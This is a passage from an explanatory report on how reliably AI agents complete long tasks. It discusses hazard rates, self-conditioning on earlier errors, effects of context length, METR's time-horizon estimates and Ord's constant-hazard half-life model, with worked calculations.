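Tower height is a matter of degree, so the researchers could not multiply pass rates. They first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. Then they simulated the whole task 10,000 times. In each simulation, a program added one of the model's recorded errors to the true height of every block, chose the two blocks that now seemed tallest, and noted how tall that tower would really be. The average is the height the model should reach if it measures as carefully in the whole task as it did in the test. They compared this prediction with the real result:

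score = (actual height − height from random choice) / (predicted height − height from random choice).

If random choice gives 15 centimetres on average, the prediction is 16.8 and the model achieves 16.2, then the score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A score of 1 means the model did as well on the whole task as its subtask results predicted. The method adjusts for ability, so a model that measures badly can still score 1.

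In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on this task and three others. Most scored below 1, particularly when they had to collect information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close enough to 1 that the difference may be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first stage of a larger task.

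Taking fewer measurements is not always a mistake. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, took three more readings of only the two that looked tallest, and built the best possible tower. Tower height is therefore better evidence of performance than the number of measurements, and most models also built towers that were too low.

Everitt and colleagues interpret the shortfall as weak goal-directedness, meaning that the models had the ability but did not fully use it. They also tested whether a long record of earlier work could explain it instead. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, which made the record at least as long as in the real task. The models generally did better than when they managed the task themselves, so length was not the main cause.

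That experiment leaves another explanation open. The researchers decided when each block needed measuring and made accuracy the explicit goal, as they had in the original subtask. In the whole task, the model has to judge how much accuracy the later choice of blocks requires, and no subtask tested that skill. In three of the four tasks, the models also needed a hint that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best, which suggests that some of them were poor at managing the work.

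Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, as one would expect if effort affected the results. Even with encouragement, its towers remained far below the predicted height. The models may also have learned in training to finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement.

The cause makes no difference to a forecast of how these models will perform, because the subtask results overestimated performance on the whole task in either case. It does matter for estimating what a model could do under better instructions, since an unused ability might appear with a different prompt. One way to tell the two causes apart would be to ask a model how many measurements a decision needs, then count how many it takes. One run of Gemini 1.5 Pro provided similar evidence. The model measured every block once, wrote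 that it should probably take several measurements of each, and went ahead without them, so in that run, at least, it made the right judgement but did not act on it.

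## Whether error rates change during a long run

Evaluators usually test a subtask at the start of a fresh conversation. In a full run, an agent may reach the same subtask after hundreds of other steps. Its context, the text it reads before each response, then holds a long record of its work and perhaps some mistakes. If the agent is less reliable by then, an estimate of end-to-end success based on the subtask test will be too high. An agent that gets every step right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without an error. If its success rate drops to 98% after step 100, the chance is 5%.

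The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, which equals one minus the conditional success rate in the product rule. Studies of long runs often report a step's success rate across all runs instead. That rate can fall even while the hazard rate stays constant, because it includes runs that had already gone wrong.

### A long task with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that only execution could fail. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

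All the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, except the two smallest, got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Its hazard rate must have averaged at least 4.5% per turn, since 0.955^15 is about 50%. Success on the first turn was therefore a poor guide to later ones. Part of the reason is that the first turn is easier, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number.

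Even over many turns, the models almost never failed when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they kept a running total of numbers supplied directly, and faster on the full task. Carrying the total forward seems to have been the main difficulty.

Sinha and colleagues also used the product rule to argue that small gains in step accuracy matter more than they appear to. If the per-step success rate p is constant and the model never repairs an error, success falls to a chosen level s after

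H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With s at 50%, raising H from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16 requires p to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each gain in p is smaller than the last, so a test of single steps would suggest that progress was slowing while the feasible length kept doubling. The formula shows how sensitive H is to p, but it makes a poor forecast for these models, whose success rate was not constant.

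### How earlier mistakes affect later steps

To avoid counting one mistake many times, Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to whatever total it had last reported. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the runs went on. To look for the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

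When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the longer context, although the totals had also grown to several hundred by then, which may have made the additions slightly harder. When more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 was lower still. Context length and the size of the totals cannot easily explain that difference, because the comparison is always at the same turn. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations of a text will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

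Larger models stayed more accurate over long runs, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when all earlier answers were correct, but they too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect on other kinds of question, where earlier wrong answers lowered performance by 10–62%, and more wrong answers lowered it further.

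Self-conditioning does not affect the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after a mistake. If any mistake ruins the task, an evaluator can ignore self-conditioning and needs only the hazard rate. Self-conditioning matters when mistakes can be repaired or a partly correct result has some value, because one early error makes the rest of the work less reliable.

It is harder to tell how often this happens to agents doing more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, mostly because the agent kept repeating a mistake. But an agent with a fixed gap in its abilities would also repeat mistakes, whatever its context contains.

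*When to Intervene?* (2026) found some evidence in the other direction. Agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. They could have been reusing what had worked, or some types of error could be easy to repair every time.

### Reasoning models

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma3 models to write out their steps did not remove self-conditioning, so written reasoning alone is not enough. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the Qwen3 models to aim for correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that deleting the models' earlier reasoning may have helped them approach each turn afresh.

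Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single response. Even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six without it. Of two 2025 models that used reasoning, GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. If GPT-5 was equally accurate at every step, its success rate per step was about 99.99%.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard scrambling function, by making 196 tool calls in order and carrying four large numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct. Another 71 runs produced no answer, some because the researchers had stopped them during development. The success rate was therefore between 20% and 62%, which corresponds to an average per-step success rate of 99.2% to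 99.8%.

In this task, deleting the model's earlier reasoning made its success rate collapse, but the Qwen3 models did well without theirs. An evaluator testing a reasoning model's late steps therefore has to handle its earlier reasoning exactly as the deployed system will.

### Success on short and long tasks

Khanal and colleagues claim that, as tasks get longer, success declines faster than the product rule predicts. They tested ten models on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs, and sorted the tasks into four classes by how long a person would need. With the standard agent program, mean success was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium, 51% on long and 52% on very long.

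One test of the claim that error rates rise during a long run treated a long task as four short ones in a row. Qwen3 30B succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at short tasks, so the product rule predicts 0.758^4, or 33%, for long tasks, but it succeeded in only 22%. Most of the other models' results contradict the claim, since eight of the ten did better on long tasks than the product rule predicts.

The overall mean of 51% is also above the 46% predicted by raising each model's rate to the fourth power and then averaging. Raising the average rate, 0.763, to the fourth power instead gives 34%, which exaggerates the difference because the models vary widely. For medium tasks, each treated as two short ones, the first method predicts 62%, close to the measured 60%. The results show no general decline beyond what the product rule predicts.

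Even a faster decline would not have shown that agents make more errors late in a run, because each class contained different tasks. The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45–60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while programming tasks that take a person just as long need 15–25. Average partial-credit scores fell from 0.90 on short programming tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but hardly changed on document processing (0.74 and 0.71).

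Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its short runs and 25% of its very long runs before completing the first subtask. They read this as a sign that agents persist in their errors, but an agent on its first subtask has little earlier work to mislead it. A simpler explanation is that the very long tasks were harder from the start.

The mathematical argument that positive correlation between errors makes a flawless run less likely has a sign error. When each step's overall success rate is fixed, positive correlation makes a flawless run more likely.

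### Step accuracy within a run

Measuring accuracy at different points in the same runs avoids comparing short tasks with long ones that may differ in other ways. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) did this with nine models, most of them released in 2024 and now long out of date. The tasks included tracking account balances, editing a string and using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. In long runs, mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last.

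Mittal concludes that the hazard rate rises during a run, but a constant hazard rate could also produce the measured fall in step accuracy. Mittal reports that step accuracy never recovered after an error, which suggests that one mistake usually made all later steps count as wrong. If the hazard rate were 3% at each of 30 steps and no run recovered, mean step accuracy would drop from 85% over the first ten steps to 46% over the last ten, a much larger fall than Mittal measured.

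*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how a single mistake can spoil later scores. Serval had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, process a long series of records and number each one. Partway through, Serval raised one of the model's own numbers by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the altered number, so every later number was wrong even though the model still added one correctly each time.

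The later steps in Mittal's tasks may also have been harder. In one task, models had to track a variable through a series of assignments mixed with distractors, and they had more of both to search through as the run went on. Mittal did not compare early and late steps of equal difficulty.

Averaging over different tasks can also hide a rising hazard rate. Suppose half of the tasks have a hazard rate of zero and the other half have a rate of 10%, so the average starts at 5%. After 20 steps, only 12% of the runs on the harder tasks are still free of errors, so the average among surviving runs falls to about 1%, although the rate has not changed on any task. Mittal's figures also come from a mix of tasks with different rates. The mean per-step success rate was 0.61, which would give 2% success over eight steps, but Mittal projects 42%. That is possible only if some combinations of model and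 task had far higher success rates than others.

The results on the hidden chain are better evidence for a rising hazard rate, because every step is the same kind of lookup. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of chains with eight links but 13% of those with sixteen. A constant hazard rate would give 0.87², or 76%, for sixteen links. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where a constant rate would give 45%. The percentages suggest only about 15 runs at each length, but a drop as large as Qwen2.5-72B's is unlikely to be due to chance. However, one smaller model did better with sixteen links (33%) than with four (7%). No hazard rate can explain that, so chance or some other feature of the test also affected the results.

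### Context length

Mittal tried to separate the effect of context length from that of the number of steps by shortening the history the model saw. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by 36% with the full history and by 50% with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, and that cutting the context makes it worse.

Sinha and colleagues found the opposite in the running-total task, where Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. Both results may be right for their own tasks. The latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, so removing those turns loses nothing useful, whereas the text deleted in Mittal's tasks may have helped. Neither experiment isolates the effect of length, because shortening a history also changes its content.

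Serval added irrelevant text before every record, which lengthened the context without removing any useful information. With this text, Qwen3-8B lost count at some point in all 20 runs of 400 steps. Without it, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. The model also had to add two numbers from each record, and its addition errors showed no clear change. Long context can therefore make a model worse at one part of a task while barely affecting another, so it would be wrong to apply the same correction for length to every subtask.

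Length was only one cause of the counting errors here. A shorter block of text that listed codes from earlier records disrupted the count more than the longer irrelevant block did. When Serval added an exact reminder of the count after the irrelevant text, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs of 200 steps, whereas it made errors in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder.

### Harder late steps

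In Serval's task, an evaluator could also easily mistake harder steps for a less reliable model. The model had to flag any record whose code had appeared before. The hazard rate for this subtask rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. But repeats of codes last seen 150 or 300 records earlier could occur only late in the run. For codes last seen 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so it got no worse at these repeats.

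The model wrongly flagged far more new codes in the second half of the run (39 of 3,740) than in the first (1 of 3,860). Handling a new code looks like the same step throughout the run, but later on there are hundreds of old codes the model could confuse it with. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the number of stored codes, the length of the context and the number of completed steps, because all three grew together.

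Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, report that GPT-4o solved 78% of rearrangement puzzles that needed ten moves and 34% of those that needed 30. The product rule predicts 0.78^3, or 47%, for the longer puzzles. They explain the shortfall with a model in which the error rate rises steadily with each step. If the error rate starts at 2.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a step, roughly as in their model, the chance of success falls to half after 22 steps. An evaluator who measured the error rate only at the first step, and assumed it stayed constant, would predict that this takes 33 steps.

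However, a puzzle that needs 30 moves is also harder to plan, so the model may be more likely to go wrong from the first move. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they estimated the error rates from overall success at each puzzle length, not from steps where all the earlier steps were correct.

Some errors cluster at one place in a run. In seven of Pai and Xian's long runs, gpt-oss-120b skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64 rounds in the calculation. An average over the last third of those runs would make this single gap look like a gradual loss of reliability.

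### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out whether reliability changes, an evaluator has to give the agent identical steps at different points and vary the history separately. Suppose the bus-lane agent has to clean a separate data file for each of 60 bus routes. The files don't depend on one another, so a mistake in one leaves the next unchanged. The evaluator could choose a set of test files and give each to the agent under four conditions:

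| Condition | Position of the test file | Earlier content |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2nd | One correctly cleaned file |
| B | 2nd | The same, plus irrelevant text as long as 48 files of work |
| C | 50th | 49 correctly cleaned files |
| D | 50th | 49 cleaned files, ten of them with mistakes |

The difference between A and B gives the effect of length. The only difference between B and C is that the extra text in C is real work, so a gap between their results would mean that the work itself helps or harms the agent, for instance by showing it a method to copy. The difference between C and D gives the effect of earlier mistakes. To check whether late steps are naturally harder, the evaluator can take the files that normally come last and test them in second position.

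The evaluator should report the results for each kind of task separately. The experiment needs almost 600 tests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate per step from 98% to 95%, at the usual 5% significance level. A fall of that size would reduce the chance of completing 100 steps without an error from 13% to 0.6%.

When later steps depend on earlier ones, the evaluator also has to make the history match the files. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a planning task, after they had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The models got 50% of the next few entries right with the original history, but only 44% when the researchers changed the history to show the correct value and left the wrong one in the plan. A note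 that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised accuracy to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content.

To test an agent on late steps without the effects of earlier errors, an evaluator must give it both a correct history and correct files. If any single error would ruin the task, the success rate from this test is the one to use in the product rule. If the agent can repair its mistakes, the evaluator also needs to know how it performs while its mistakes are still in both the history and the files.

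## Success rates as tasks get longer

If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its success rate should fall by a predictable amount as tasks get longer. A benchmark with tasks of many lengths can test this prediction, although it compares different tasks instead of following single runs. The best-known such benchmark comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR uses it to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a person needs to do it.

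### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task was to pick out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The method has three steps:

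1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where no such times exist, researchers estimate the length.
2. Each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.

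The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are therefore (h/t)^β. Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The odds are even for a 60-minute task, 2 to 1 for a 30-minute task and 4 to 1 for a 15-minute task. Odds of 4 to 1 mean 80% success, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. In general, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

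A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

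The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. For models from 2024 alone, the doubling time was 143 days. These horizons apply only to work similar to the tasks tested. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, though both were growing at similar rates.

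### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

The benchmark soon became too easy to measure the best models well. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). An evaluator cannot put a useful upper limit on a model's horizon without enough tasks that the model fails. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

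METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It gives the doubling time in METR's earlier chart as four months, which is close to the faster recent rate and well below the original seven months.

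Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But a doubling time measured on tasks that a program can grade does not show how fast models are improving at tasks that require judgment.

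Critics have also questioned the trend on the original kind of task. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more long task is almost certain to continue the exponential trend. Single tasks do matter a great deal at the top of the range. When METR excluded the few tasks whose text was public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because these included a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. But the choice of curve can't account for the rise from two seconds to several hours.

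The length of each task is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the final estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR's data therefore support the growth rate much better than any one model's horizon, and a forecast for a particular task length depends on that horizon.

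### Ord's half-life model

Two months after the original paper, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler description of how success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. If λ is this hazard rate, the chance of getting through t minutes without failing is

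S(t) = e^(−λt).

At the 50% horizon h, this chance is one half, so λ = ln(2)/h. Substituting gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks.

The formula also relates the horizons at different success rates. Setting S(t) equal to a target p and solving for t gives

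t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

For 80% success, t is 0.322h, or about a third of the half-life. For 90% it is 0.152h, about a seventh, and for 99% it is 0.0145h, about a seventieth. The agent with a two-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of 39 minutes and a 99% horizon of under two minutes. Ord calculates that if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

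This pattern would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 60-minute task, it has an 89% chance on each of six 10-minute pieces, since 0.89^6 is about 50%. Dividing the task into 60 one-minute pieces gives the same end-to-end rate. Ord treats the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of such chains and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

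That inference is much weaker than the formula. Success rates would also fall with length if longer tasks contained harder work, and a benchmark of separate tasks can't distinguish these explanations. Ord claimed only that a constant hazard rate was roughly true of METR's tasks, called for a formal comparison with other curves, and said nobody knew whether the model applied to other sets of tasks.

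### The 80% horizons of recent models

When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon. He considered this close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. Later models departed further from the prediction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Opus 4.5. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is inferred from METR's remark that one change to the data "almost doubles" it to over two hours.

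| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | 80% horizon estimated by METR | Estimated 80% horizon as a share of 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | roughly 1 h | roughly 9% |

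If the 80% horizon is short compared with the 50% horizon, the success rate falls early and then levels off, so the hazard rate is higher on short tasks than on long ones. Taken at face value, the table is strong evidence against a constant hazard rate.

But much of the gap comes from how METR fitted the curve. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. When a model occasionally fails one, the fitted curve has to become shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only added successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, more than a fifth of the 50% horizon.

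The failures on short tasks are real, and they are hard to reconcile with a constant hazard rate. At a constant rate, an agent with a 12-hour half-life should fail only 1.4% of 15-minute tasks. But a few such failures are a poor basis for estimating the task length at which success falls to 80%.

Errors in the analysis push the ratio in the same direction. Before March 2026, a mistake in METR's fitting procedure made every curve too shallow and affected the published figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because some long tasks are labelled as short and some short tasks as long. METR's rough correction for these errors would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR could not rule out zero change.

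METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be about 28% of its 50% horizon, not far from Ord's figure of one third. The apparent decline in this ratio from one model to the next is also doubtful, because METR predicted results on unseen groups of tasks best when it gave all models the same slope, which would make the ratio the same for every model. The published horizons therefore suggest that the hazard rate falls with task length, but they don't establish by how much.

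### How a mixture of tasks lowers the hazard rate

The hazard rate can fall without agents becoming more reliable as they work. As with Mittal's mix of tasks, averaging over tasks with different hazard rates can produce a falling rate even if the rate is constant on each task, as Ord pointed out.

Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry a 20% risk:

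| Steps completed | Low-risk runs surviving | High-risk runs surviving | All runs surviving | Average hazard rate at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 33% | 64% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 11% | 51% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 82% | 1% | 41% | 1.3% |

The average hazard rate falls from 10.5% to 3.0% over the first ten steps, though no agent has improved. An evaluator who assumed a constant hazard rate would square the 51% success rate at ten steps and predict 26% at twenty, but the actual rate is 41%. The mixture also widens the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons. Success falls to 80% after about two steps and to 50% after about ten, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

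GPT-5's results on METR's benchmark show a mixture of this sort. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its 50% horizon. It always failed on about another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, six runs of the same task would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict whether GPT-5 can do a two-hour task from the task's length alone.

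OpenAI's records of its own research work show a similar pattern outside the benchmark. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that agents in October 2026 completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant hazard rate, the success rate on the longer tasks would be about 21% (0.46²), since they are roughly twice as long. In March, the success rates were 23% and 13%, and the same calculation predicts 5% for the longer tasks.

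The tasks covered different kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers may also have given agents long tasks only when they expected success, which would further slow the decline in success rates as tasks get longer.

Neither METR's curves nor OpenAI's success rates record where each run failed, so they do not show whether step accuracy changes within a run.

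### Logistic, constant-hazard and Weibull curves

The Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail, includes Ord's model as a special case. With h again as the 50% horizon, it can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls with task length if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The hazard rate of METR's logistic curve also falls at every length if β is 1 or less.

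The choice of curve makes the most difference far from the 50% horizon. The table below uses Opus 4.5's published 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The logistic curve (β = 0.58) and the Weibull curve (k = 0.48) can also match its 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The constant-hazard curve cannot, because the 50% horizon fixes its only parameter, the half-life.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
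|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 0.1% | 21% | 12% |
| Length at which success is 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

For a 48-hour task, the logistic curve gives a success rate about 200 times the constant-hazard estimate. Even the logistic and Weibull curves, which agree exactly at the 80% and 50% success rates, differ by almost a factor of two at 48 hours.

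Ord compared the constant-hazard and logistic curves by eye for six models and judged that they fitted about equally well overall. He preferred the constant-hazard curve, which is simpler. METR later compared the Weibull curve with the logistic and several others, but not with the constant-hazard curve. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and measured how well it predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with a single slope for all models did best, and the Weibull and ordinary logistic curves were close behind. The data therefore give little reason to choose between two curves that make quite different predictions for long tasks.

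All three curves assume that difficulty for an AI system rises smoothly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). He used a spline, a flexible curve made of joined segments, to estimate how difficult tasks of each length were for AI from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

The spline was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that took 2 minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR had assumed. A constant hazard rate can't produce this plateau. With a half-life of one hour, for example, success would fall from 98% on 2-minute tasks to 71% on 30-minute tasks.

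The plateau also affects how to interpret past progress. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee reports that METR's horizon estimates rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so most of that tenfold increase fell within the easier range. Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

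The cause of the plateau is less clear. Kwa and colleagues took their shortest tasks from a separate collection, and success rates jumped at about one minute, where the tasks switch from one collection to the other. The 2-minute tasks may therefore be unusually hard for their length. If so, the plateau is specific to these tasks and might not appear in another benchmark.

### Why nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon

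In a later METR article on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, observed that some work is worth delegating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. He argued that existing benchmarks cannot measure horizons at 99% reliability. A reliable estimate would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, compared with 228 in METR's whole benchmark. Even 300 successes on 300 tasks would only just rule out a failure rate above 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding on all 300.

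The tasks must be diverse because the rare failures may all come from one kind of work. If the benchmark omits that kind, the agent will look more reliable than it is.

Measuring a 99% horizon also requires nearly all the tasks to be free of faults. If 2% have wrong answers or impossible instructions, even a perfect agent will score 98%. Its estimated 99% horizon would then be zero, because it would not reach 99% at any length. Kwa therefore wants far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. A few faulty tasks have little effect on a 50% horizon.

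Calculating the 99% horizon from METR's existing curve does not solve the problem, because the result depends heavily on the type of curve used. For Opus 4.5, it is two seconds, seven seconds or four minutes. Kwa warns that even the 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement. METR's logistic curve has only two adjustable parameters, so better results on very long tasks can make the curve shallower and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model has become no worse at short tasks. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are similar, but the current 99% horizon cannot be calculated from a growth rate alone.

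The same uncertainty affects predictions of success on long tasks from results on short ones. Suppose an agent completes 95% of 15-minute tasks, and an evaluator wants to predict its success rate on eight-hour tasks, which are 32 times as long. A constant hazard rate gives 0.95^32, or 19%. A logistic curve with Opus 4.5's slope gives 71%. The rate would be 95% if the agent always fails at one kind of work, which makes up 5% of tasks, never fails at any other kind, and each long task involves only one kind.

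Suppose the hazard rate is constant within each kind of task, and the long tasks include the same kinds in the same proportions as the short ones. Mixing kinds of task can then make the constant-hazard estimate too low but not too high, because the average of several success rates, each raised to the 32nd power, is never less than their average raised to the 32nd power. An evaluator can narrow the range of possible success rates on the long tasks by running each short task many times and estimating the hazard rate separately for each kind.

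The lower limit no longer holds if long tasks require something that short ones do not, such as keeping a large design consistent or deciding what to do next, or if they come from a different setting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from companies' internal data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his reading of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, has an 80% horizon of four hours. Some of this difference arises because the companies' researchers know their own projects and would finish the work faster than METR's contractors. But Naam's OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests, so faulty tasks are unlikely to explain the rest.

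## How human effort and fatigue differ from AI failure on long tasks

Time horizons measure difficulty by how long a task takes people, which is misleading when a long task is many short ones. A thousand one-minute sums take a person almost 17 hours. Because no sum depends on another, software can run them all at once and finish in about the time one takes. A model that can do one of these sums needs no further ability to do a thousand.

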